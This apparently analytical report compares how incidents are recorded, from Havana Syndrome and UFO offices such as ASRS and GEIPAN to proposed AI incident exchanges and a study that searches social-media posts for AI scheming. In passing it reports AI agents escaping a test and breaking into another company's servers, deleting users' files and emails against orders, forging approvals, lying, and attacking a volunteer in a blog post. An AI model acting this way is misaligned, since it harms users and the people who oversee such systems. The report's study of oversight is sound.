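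Patients also came to link their care with the cause of their symptoms. In War on the Rocks, an affected officer describes an apology from a White House official as vindication and as confirmation of a "massive coverup". An apology for poor treatment is not evidence of an attack, but the two are hard to keep separate when an agency has used its view of the cause to decide who gets help.

### The withdrawal

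On 11 June 2026 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments. 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026) describes a memo to the intelligence agencies which stated that analysts had selectively excluded evidence against their conclusions and left out information needed to judge the quality of their sources. An official quoted by The Washington Times said the analysts had also suppressed alternative analyses, relied on an "ethically flawed medical study" and limited intelligence collection to protect a conclusion based on a lack of evidence.

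Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the excluded intelligence is secret. The public summaries count somewhat against the charge about alternative analyses. Both describe the dissenting views, and analysts new to the subject helped set out four ways the 2025 assessment could be wrong.

The summaries better support other charges. In 2023 the agencies relied on unpublished preliminary NIH data. In 2025 they considered only published research, which excluded recent laboratory work on radio-frequency energy with "mixed preliminary results". Either rule is defensible, but in both years the agencies used the one that favoured the majority's conclusion. The 2025 summary also cites the NIH research without mentioning that the study had been suspended over complaints of coercion. If agencies did limit collection, that would matter most, because it would raise *d* and make the lack of evidence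 less meaningful.

Sceptics have reasons to think politics influenced the decision. Well before the withdrawal, Scientific American's *A ‘Havana Syndrome’ Investigation in Congress Rests on Politics, Not Science* argued that credulous lawmakers and the first Trump administration had helped create a dubious syndrome. Skeptic's *Selling Fear and Half-Truths* makes a similar complaint about *60 Minutes*. Gabbard withdrew the assessments shortly before leaving office, after months of pressure from Crawford, by then chairman of the full House Intelligence Committee. She did not publish a replacement when she withdrew them.

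Even The Steady State's *Tulsi’s Final Intelligence Failure*, which is scathing about Gabbard, calls the original assessment "significantly flawed". But the CIA's leadership probably did not set out to clear Russia. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that William Burns, then the CIA director, had expected to find Russia responsible and gradually changed his mind as the evidence failed to appear.

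The sceptics' more important point is that withdrawing a badly argued conclusion does not establish the opposite one, which is true whatever Gabbard's motives were. Even if every charge in the memo is true, the cause of the remaining cases is still unknown, and no public evidence ties a weapon to a particular victim.

### Where the matter stands

The government now seems to have no official public assessment of the cause. Gabbard's office promised a further review, but Lillis reported that it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow Gabbard's departure.

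Near the end of the Biden administration, the government secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. In January 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Department of Homeland Security about the purchase (*Homeland Republicans Investigate Reports of ‘Havana Syndrome’ Device Acquired by DHS*, 2026). The 2023 assessment had listed evidence that would reopen the question, including a device that caused the reported effects and that an adversary was using at the time. Buying this device years later establishes neither point, though testing it could help establish the first.

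In July the Pentagon announced that it had paid nearly $3 million to affected personnel, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), an opinion piece that calls for stronger oversight. The Pentagon also renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team. The new name, like the title of the 2021 law, implies a cause that investigators have not established. The same month, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a phone-tracking firm had joined a government task force on the syndrome. A law signed in December 2025 requires intelligence leaders to write standard guidelines for reporting cases.

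The dispute over how patients were treated continued on 8 December 2026, when a House committee accused intelligence agencies of a years-long effort to downplay the cases. According to RIA Novosti's *ЦРУ пыталось дискредитировать результаты исследования "гаванского синдрома"* (2026), the committee found that CIA staff had repeatedly accused patients of faking symptoms and that patients had to join the NIH study to get care. RIA is a Russian state agency, and Russia is the main suspect, so its choice of what to report may not be neutral. The finding about access to care matches complaints that the Senate committee had already heard. The reported accusations of faking conflict with the agencies' public position that everyone had reported honestly.

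### Keeping care, investigation and verdict apart

The Senate committee recommended "reasonable firewalls" between the CIA's investigation and its handling of individual cases. It also wanted the CIA to accept a person's account when deciding on care and benefits unless the agency had definitive evidence against it. A fuller separation (our inference) would have doctors decide on care, investigators collect evidence about each report, and a third group judge the cause of the incidents as a whole.

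This would have changed who got help. If CIA staff had won compensation at the same rate as other officials, 67% of CIA applicants would have succeeded by the end of 2023, instead of 21%. This is a rough estimate because the two groups' cases may have differed.

It would also have produced better evidence. Investigators with their own mandate would have had no reason to stop medical tests in January 2022 just because analysts had reached an interim conclusion. The Pentagon has since planned a study that would examine people within 72 hours of an incident, to fill what the committee calls a major gap. Patients who already had care could have refused to join the NIH study without fear of losing that care.

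A firewall might not have changed the 2023 conclusion, because it would not have produced evidence of a weapon. But it would have made it harder to accuse the analysts of trying to deny people care. After the withdrawal, Crawford said in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2026) that officials had used the assessment to discredit victims and impede their access to care. A firewall would also have let analysts revise their conclusions without patients having to worry about their benefits.

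The drawbacks of separation are that the government would pay to treat some people with ordinary illnesses and that the offer of benefits might attract more mistaken reports. Some payments, such as workers' compensation for injuries suffered at work, also legitimately depend on the cause. A reasonable compromise is to treat people based on their symptoms but require more evidence for long-term compensation. Investigators would still need medical records, but they could ask for consent after care had begun.

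The same division would suit AI reports. Suppose a user reports that an agent deleted a client's files and lied about it. Support staff can confirm the deletion and restore the files the same day, without deciding whether the agent lied. Investigators can then ask for the session log, and the user should be able to refuse without losing the support staff's help. Investigators may need months to settle whether the agent deceived anyone, and their answer may change, as Dwyer's explanation of his own case did. Until then, the office should file the case under "unrequested deletion" rather than "deception".

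## Two civilian systems: NASA's aviation reports and France's GEIPAN

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report mistakes and hazards to NASA voluntarily and confidentially. It separates the people who study mistakes from those who could punish them. GEIPAN, an office of the French space agency, grades UFO reports and publishes its case files.

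### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA started a national reporting program the next year and soon realised that few pilots would report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power over pilots.

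Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN development official, describes an ordinary ASRS report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* While flying in California, he briefly clipped the corner of some restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing happened, but the same mix-up could occur on a worse day. A report like his goes through five steps:

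1. The pilot files a form with his name and phone number on a detachable strip. To qualify for immunity, he must do so within ten days.
2. At least two analysts with long experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read it. They look first for hazards that somebody should fix at once, and they merge reports of the same event.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the pilot.
4. Staff return the strip to him as proof that he filed, and remove details that could identify him.
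5. The anonymous account can then go into a public database. NASA sends urgent hazards to the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport as an alert, and its monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, retells instructive reports for anyone who flies.

The immunity is narrow. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was his first in five years. A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the report itself against him, unless it concerns a crime or accident.

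ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, no reporter's identity has ever been exposed.

These numbers can't measure how often things go wrong. People choose whether to report, and the immunity affects their choice. A pilot who knows that radar recorded his error has more to gain from filing than one whose error nobody saw. If airspace violations outnumber reports of fatigue in the database, the reason may only be that radar records violations but not fatigue. NASA warns users that the count of any type of event is at best a lower limit on the true number. It also doesn't verify most accounts.

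ASRS is much better at showing how things go wrong than how often. Accascina's report alone showed that two phrases with opposite meanings can sound alike when part of a transmission is missing, which is enough to justify changing the wording without knowing the rate. An AI office could also use voluntary reports to find faults worth fixing, but it would need a different method, such as checking a random sample of sessions, to find out how common they are.

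### NASA's panel on UAP

In 2022 NASA appointed 16 scientists and other specialists, chaired by the astrophysicist David Spergel, to advise it on studying UAP. In its September 2023 report, the panel concluded that stigma was probably reducing the number of reports and so the data available to scientists. Some panel members had received online abuse for taking part. The panel also proposed using ASRS to collect pilots' UAP reports.

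*Recommendations to Improve Acquisition and Management of Aviation-Related UAP Data* (Snow, Platte and colleagues, 2023) had made the same proposal three months earlier. At the time, the FAA still referred pilots to private UFO centres. The one it named, the National UFO Reporting Center, had a staff of two and no longer investigated cases. When Snow and colleagues asked a larger group, the Mutual UFO Network, for its aviation reports, nearly half of those it sent were unrelated to aviation. So a pilot's report could leave the aviation system without anyone checking it for a safety problem.

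Burstein and colleagues supported the panel's proposal but identified three obstacles. ASRS had no category for UAP, so analysts could not easily find UAP reports in it. It would need more money and staff to handle these reports. It also removed the date and time of each event, which analysts need to identify what the pilot saw.

The last obstacle is the most serious, because the date and time could also identify the flight and its crew. Burstein and colleagues suggested that pilots could volunteer the date, time and their contact details. ASRS analysts could also check satellite positions before they remove the details, since they already hold the full report for a while. That would settle many cases without identifying anyone. But NASA would have to keep the exact times in a sealed file to allow later searches like the one in which AARO matched archived sightings to Starlink flares.

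ASRS's immunity would also do little for these pilots, because a pilot who sees an odd light has usually broken no rule and there is no penalty to waive. He may fear ridicule, his employer or the loss of his medical certificate. Confidentiality helps with all three, but only if the report goes straight to NASA. Burstein and colleagues note that most airlines run their own safety reporting programs, which automatically pass reports on to ASRS, so a pilot who uses one has already told his airline.

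The proposal had made little visible progress by February 2025, when Burstein and colleagues submitted the final revision of their paper and ASRS still had no UAP category. The FAA's October 2025 rule instead sends reports through air traffic control to a national security desk. This is faster and preserves the time and position, which suits cases where the object might be a drone near an airport, but it offers less confidentiality than ASRS. The two could work together, with controllers passing on the facts during the flight and ASRS later taking a fuller account from anyone reluctant to speak on the radio.

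### How GEIPAN grades a case

GEIPAN began in 1977 under a slightly different name. It is part of CNES, the French space agency, in Toulouse, and a small staff runs it with the help of trained volunteers. Witnesses can write to it directly or give a statement to the gendarmerie, the police force that covers rural France. GEIPAN can ask the air force, the civil aviation authority and the weather service for records.

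Investigators score each case from 0 to 1 on two scales. *Consistency* measures the evidence. It is the amount of information, *I*, multiplied by its reliability, *F*:

$$C = I \times F$$

Multiplying means that a long account from an unreliable source scores low, as does a reliable account with almost nothing in it. *Strangeness* is the distance between the evidence and the closest known phenomenon. It is low if a balloon would explain nearly everything the witness described, and high if every known explanation leaves important details unexplained. The two scores together determine the class:

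| Class | Meaning | Strangeness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified | Very low | High enough to be sure |
| B | Probably identified | Low | Good enough for a likely answer |
| C | Cannot be identified for lack of data | Any | Too low |
| D | Unexplained after investigation | High | High |

Class A matches this report's "resolved", and class C matches its "unresolved for lack of data". Class B sets apart the many cases in which an explanation fits well but nobody can confirm it. Blue Book's final table counted such cases as explained. Class D resembles Blue Book's "unidentified", except that a panel of outside experts reviews each case before GEIPAN assigns it to that class.

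### One evening in November 1990

On the evening of 5 November 1990, the third stage of a Soviet Proton rocket broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere, and people across France saw the burning pieces cross the sky slowly and in silence. Many described them as one enormous craft, often a triangle, with lights along its edges.

The scores below are illustrative. Suppose GEIPAN had only one letter about that evening, which described a silent triangle the size of a stadium but gave no time or direction. With *I* at 0.3 and *F* at 0.6, consistency would be 0.18. Either a falling rocket or aircraft flying in formation might explain the letter, so the case would go into class C.

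If the witness added the time and the direction of travel, *I* might rise to 0.7 and consistency to 0.42. Investigators could then compare the account with the rocket's path. The match would reduce the strangeness, because a row of separate lights against a dark sky can look like the edge of a solid object. A single witness might still be mistaken about the time, so class B seems right.

In reality there were hundreds of accounts. They agreed on the time and the path, which might put *I* and *F* at 0.9 each and consistency at 0.81. Because a known re-entry matched the time and place, the case would be class A. If no rocket, satellite or meteor had matched, the same strong evidence would have put it in class D.

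The case also shows a weakness in using one score for reliability. Hundreds of independent witnesses made the time and path very reliable, but many of them wrongly concluded that they had seen a solid craft. Their agreement didn't make that conclusion reliable, because they shared the same illusion. It would be safer to score what witnesses saw (lights, a direction, a duration) separately from what they concluded. Similarly, if fifty users report that an agent lied, their reports may be good evidence that its statements were false but poor evidence that it intended to deceive them.

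### When unexplained cases get explained

GEIPAN has published its case files online since 2007, with witnesses' names removed. When the archive opened, about a quarter of its roughly 1,600 cases were in class D. The archive has since grown to more than 3,000 cases. About two-thirds are in class A or B, about 3% are in D, and nearly all the rest are in C.

GEIPAN must have reclassified many old cases to produce that fall. Class D held a quarter of the earlier 1,600 cases, or 400. If GEIPAN had explained every later case but reclassified none of those 400, they would still make up 13% of the roughly 3,000 total. The actual share is 3%, or about 90 cases, so at least 300 or so must have left class D. GEIPAN has been re-examining its oldest files, and in the revised entries it gives the previous class and attributes the new conclusion to better software and more experience. For example, software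 that reconstructs the night sky can show that the Moon was exactly where a witness saw a glowing disc.

Leaving class D doesn't always mean that investigators found an explanation. They sometimes move a case to class C because they decide the original evidence was weaker than it had seemed. They may also have become more willing to accept ordinary explanations, as some UFO researchers complain. Blue Book's share of unidentified cases may have fallen for the same reason, but GEIPAN's critics can challenge a new explanation more easily because they can read the file and identify the details it leaves out.

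The scheme would transfer well to AI reports, though this is an inference because GEIPAN does not deal with AI. Consistency would depend on how much of the session log survives and whether anyone could have altered it. Strangeness would measure how much the event differs from the most similar known fault. When Dwyer first reported that an agent had forged his approval, no familiar fault seemed to fit, so strangeness was fairly high. He later suggested that the software had mislabelled the agent's own message, which lowered the strangeness even though he had no new evidence about the session. The case would be a B at best, because nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the cause. An office would need to date each score, since strangeness depends on which faults people know about at the time.

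### Why Britain closed its desk

By contrast, Britain's Ministry of Defence closed its public UFO hotline and the desk behind it on 1 December 2009, after collecting reports for more than 50 years. In a briefing for the defence secretary the previous month, which the National Archives later released, officials argued that no report had ever revealed a threat to the United Kingdom, that the work had no defence value, and that a surge in sightings was taking staff away from more useful tasks. The desk had received 643 reports in 2009, about three times as many as in 2008.

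Officials were right that a defence ministry should judge the desk by its value to defence. Closing a reporting channel does little harm if another channel catches the same events, and Britain kept its radars and air defence controllers, who would notice a hostile aircraft sooner than a member of the public reporting lights in the sky.

The case for closing an office is weaker if it serves purposes besides detecting threats. GEIPAN's reports have shown no threat to France either, but CNES values explaining the sky to the public and keeping an archive for scientists. The British ministry also decided to destroy any further reports after 30 days, which ruled out the kind of re-examination that has led GEIPAN to reclassify most of its class D cases.

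An AI developer might want to close a public reporting form for similar reasons. It should first take a sample of the genuine faults that users reported and count how many its own monitoring had already caught. If monitoring had caught all of them, the form would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

### An ASRS for AI agents

A group of companies has proposed a reporting system for AI that borrows from ASRS. In July 2026 Nvidia and other firms founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later the alliance published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example and says SAFE will focus on "learning rather than blame".

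According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it should not. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would still have to report an event if its model had mistaken a real system for a simulation. This is a good rule because it lets an office record a break-in without first determining the model's intent.

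The deadlines are tight:

| When | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisation affected |
| Within 72 hours | Tell customers whose data it may have exposed |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Report on repairs |

Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions, software versions and a full timeline. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) adds that reviewers would check whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a safeguard that everyone assumed was working. They could then recommend fixes such as blocking an agent's internet access by default. If members complied, SAFE would have far better evidence than most UFO offices have had.

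But SAFE would resemble ASRS less than its supporters suggest. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the program was modelled on NASA's system and compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. ASRS collects people's accounts of mistakes and near misses, not flight recorder data. It leaves accidents to government investigators, who do use the recorders. SAFE would put both jobs in one organisation, and an engineer might hesitate to report a small mistake to a body that also collects evidence about serious break-ins.

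Removing identities would be harder too, because a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If an anonymous report described an agent escaping a cyber test, anyone who follows the news could guess the company.

### Who would hold the reports

Accascina supports the comparison with ASRS but argues that the draft omits its most important feature, a public body in the role NASA plays. Under the draft, the participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". He proposes that bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that already monitors AI incidents, help define the categories and spread the lessons. These bodies would have no veto and would not see confidential reports.

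Under the alliance's draft, governance would be independent so that no single vendor controls the findings. In September the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. This arrangement protects members from one another but does less for outsiders, because all the members could share an interest in keeping an embarrassing pattern quiet. To address this, Accascina proposes keeping individual reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that someone else can review.

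A government host is not necessarily better. Hoefer reports that the White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and the official designing its process works at the Pentagon. The Pentagon buys AI and can classify what it learns, so it would be a poor substitute for NASA, which gained pilots' trust partly because it had no use for the mistakes they admitted. A better host would understand the technology, have no power to fine anyone, and be free to publish.

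### What immunity would buy

SAFE offers companies no legal protection. TinyFish quotes the draft's line that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a victim's lawyer could demand the logs a company had preserved for SAFE. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, particularly after the summer's break-ins. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered.

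These two objections are connected. Let *P* be what an incident would cost a company in penalties and damages, *r* the cost of reporting in staff time and embarrassment, and *q* the chance that somebody else uncovers the incident. Without immunity, reporting costs *P* + *r* and silence costs *qP* on average, so a company that looks only at cost will stay silent. With full immunity, it will report if

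$$r < qP$$

If the penalty *P* is $10 million and the cost of reporting that remains after immunity, *r*, is $500,000, immunity works only when the chance that outsiders find out, *q*, is above 5%. If outsiders would almost never find out, even complete immunity won't produce reports. Immunity is valuable to a pilot because radar may have recorded the incident.

Lawmakers could instead offer no immunity and impose an extra fine for hiding an incident. The fine would have to exceed $42.5 million if *q* is 20%, but only $11 million if *q* is 50%. Better detection therefore makes both approaches cheaper. Companies have other reasons to report, including duties to customers and a wish to learn from each other. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" on the proposal, though he was presumably hearing mostly from firms that were already interested.

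Pilots also have narrower immunity than the kind critics think lawmakers would refuse. ASRS gives no protection for accidents, and an AI agent breaking into another company's servers is closer to an accident than to a minor airspace violation. An AI scheme that followed aviation closely would leave companies liable for break-ins and protect only near misses and minor, unintended violations. Lawmakers might accept that more readily. They could also copy the rule that stops the FAA from using a report as evidence, while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs from the company.

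The White House may be moving towards wider protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reported in November that the task force had urged agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This needs confirmation because the item relies on an unnamed official and places a "Thursday" meeting on 14 November, which was a Saturday. Even if it is accurate, a promise by regulators would not stop private lawsuits.

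In early September, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance had grown to more than 120 organisations by August, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. A month later, The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, helped write the draft, but the company whose models broke in had not committed to following it. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much support the guidelines would get. As Fischer and Presta point out, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, so a developer outside SAFE has few other obligations to report them.

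SAFE also enrols organisations, whereas ASRS takes reports from individuals. A co-pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. Under SAFE's rules for members, an engineer who noticed a near miss would apparently need their employer to send the report, and the employer might decide it was not worth the effort.

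## Public AI incident databases and the search of posts about deceptive AI

SAFE would depend on companies to send in reports, but two public collections already catalogue AI incidents without their help. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely mainly on news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, used posts on X instead.

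### How news stories become incidents

Anyone can submit a report to AIID. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most submissions are news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Editors decide whether each one describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so near misses count as incidents and nobody has to prove the harm.

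The editors also merge reports by hand, attaching each new one to an existing incident or opening a new entry. In October 2024 AIID held 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could match reports to incidents. The best model compared a report's title and text with the existing entries, and the correct incident was among its top three suggestions 98% of the time. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database. Editors also have to recognise when a report describes a new incident, which is probably harder.

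The OECD automates the whole process. A news service draws on more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then label each group an "incident" if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, or a "hazard" if it could plausibly do so. According to beSpacific's summary of the OECD's definition, the harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss that AIID would list as an incident would be at most a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

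AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 and has since passed 1,690. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards at the end of October, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. That is an increase of about 37 entries a day, compared with fewer than two a day at AIID between May and July.

Much of this gap comes from how the OECD counts. Its software processes the news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after an event can create a second entry. It also includes general stories about a trend. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching OECD entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

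The OECD's labels are inconsistent too. In late October the monitor listed an AI-guided injection into a mouse's brain as an incident, although nobody had reported any harm. The stated reason was that the procedure was risky, which would make the procedure a hazard. Two entries dated 30 October concern the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to one, hackers who used AI were responsible, but according to the other, AI was not involved.

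### What the news leaves out

An incident reaches these databases only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells someone who publishes it. The database must then find and accept the story. Mengesha and colleagues describe six such filters. If each one let through half of the events that reached it, fewer than 2% would end up in a database. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to get through, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably isn't.

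Editors' interests also affect which incidents a database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed stories about faked media around its election and then searched for earlier ones. The search preserved incidents that the international press had largely ignored, but it doesn't show whether Kosovo has more such incidents than other countries. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as rates.

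Entries can also arrive late. In February 2026 an AI agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite her commands to stop. AIID added the case in its May to July batch, whereas the X study found 112 posts about it spread over 17 days.

Even an accurate count of news stories can rise while AI systems become safer per conversation. AIID's matches for the chatbot and self-harm cases rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which a user sought support from a chatbot over self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots.

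### Why companies and governments keep few records

Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, had expected companies and governments to build similar collections and share them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why this has mostly not happened.

Companies understand their own failures best, but keeping a record of them is legally risky. People can sue over the harms it describes, and courts can order a company to hand over its internal records, so an honest account of what went wrong could become evidence against the company. McGregor thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

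McGregor bases this on eight years of running the database and advising others, not on a survey of companies. But the incentive is plausible, because a company that writes a frank report, unlike a pilot who reports to NASA, may increase the damages it has to pay.

He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make the company's products safer, but it would not help other developers avoid the same fault, and people harmed by the product might find it harder to prove their case. Many companies already keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints. An outside investigator might obtain more information by asking for these than by asking for a list of incidents.

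Governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades because doing so helps both companies and the public. Collecting records of harm is politically harder. These records could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so those companies have a reason to resist. Existing legal duties to report cover only the most serious cases. McGregor suggests that governments start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such and broaden the collection later. He sees promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, which would define the main terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

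A reporting system that started with security incidents would cover this year's break-ins by AI agents, but it would at first leave out most of the incidents in AIID, including cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. Only 11 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup fall in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for evidence of *scheming* in firsthand accounts from users, rather than relying on companies or the news. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend.

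The search collected 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word or emoji suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420 (5.4%). It was instructed to keep borderline posts because a later stage could reject them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9.

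| Score | What the post contains | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | not given |
| 1 | An ordinary error, a misunderstanding or deliberate misuse by the user | not given |
| 2 | A claim of scheming without evidence | not given |
| 3 | Some evidence, but other explanations are at least as plausible | not given |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour, but the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation is still plausible | not given |
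| 5 | Clear evidence, and scheming or related behaviour is the more plausible explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of a serious case | 0 |

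The 895 posts that scored 5 or more described 698 unique incidents. Not all of these incidents were scheming, because a post could qualify if the AI either acted against its user's wishes or concealed something. Many of the agents disobeyed openly. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking the volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software library.

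The scale also uses one number to represent how strong the evidence is, how well an innocent explanation fits and how serious the behaviour is. A post might score 4 because the screenshot cuts off half of an alarming exchange, or because a complete transcript has a likely innocent cause. Investigators should look for the rest of the conversation in the first case, but could probably close the second. GEIPAN's two scales would distinguish these cases.

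### Merging the duplicates

The researchers merged duplicates in three steps:

1. Software grouped posts whose summaries used similar wording, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups.
2. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, provided their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690.
3. A review of every group with three or more posts corrected some mistakes and brought the total to 698.

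The software had merged six separate occasions on which Claude deleted users' data, apparently because the product and the action were the same, so the review was necessary. But the review also introduced errors. It split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although by the study's own descriptions they cover two deletions, a later report of each, and a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of the deletions seems to be a case the press covered in July 2025, before the study period began. The appendix calls the review "manual" but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so the model that scored the posts may also have checked the merging.

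A few miscounts like these hardly change a total of 698. Without merging, the total would have been much more distorted, because one in eight of the 895 posts was about Summer Yue's emails.

### Checking the model against people

To test the scoring, the researchers chose 52 posts, some with examples of the behaviour they were looking for and some without. Two experts scored each post, and the researchers combined their scores into a consensus. Nine language models then each scored the same posts three times.

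The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts scored 0.70 against each other, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus, the highest of the nine models. The study describes this as exceeding the agreement between humans.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual errors. A consensus is therefore easier to agree with than a single person. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and two experts agree at level *r*, a third expert of the same quality should agree with their average at about

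$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

With *r* = 0.70, this gives 0.76. The model did about as well as another expert would have, which is still impressive. The 0.77 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 52 posts to pick the best of nine models.

The model's agreement with an expert on chosen examples doesn't show how many of the 895 posts were false alarms. The model scored 183,420 posts, and only about one in 205 received a 5. If it had wrongly passed 0.25% of the posts it scored, about 459 would be false alarms, or about half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, its true error rate could still have been as high as 5.6% (at 95% confidence). Experts could estimate the number of false alarms more directly by investigating a random sample of the 895 posts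 and contacting the people who posted them.

The count also depends heavily on the cut-off, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. If the model scored every incident one point too high, only 182 would remain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which covers a project that uses language models to classify AIID's incidents, warns that such ratings can cluster in a narrow part of a scale. That may have happened here, but the scores could also cluster at 5 because minor incidents are more common than serious ones.

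### "Default to mundane error"

The scoring prompt ends with a list of rules for the model. One is "If in doubt … default to mundane error", and another is to choose the lower score when unsure between two.

These rules matter because language models often make things up, and users who catch them doing so may call it lying. Real cases are so rare among the posts that a looser rule could fill the catalogue with ordinary mistakes and give critics good reason to dismiss all of it. The rules don't exclude every doubtful case, however. The study counted Dwyer's forged approval, for which he later proposed a mundane cause.

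The rule's drawback is that "mundane error" covers both posts in which the error is obvious and posts in which nobody can tell. The model's answer form has a true-or-false field for mundane error but no field for "cannot tell". Blue Book's final table blurred the same distinction. Scores of 3 and 4 preserve some of the doubt, but the study does not report how many posts received them, which would show how much the results depend on the rule.

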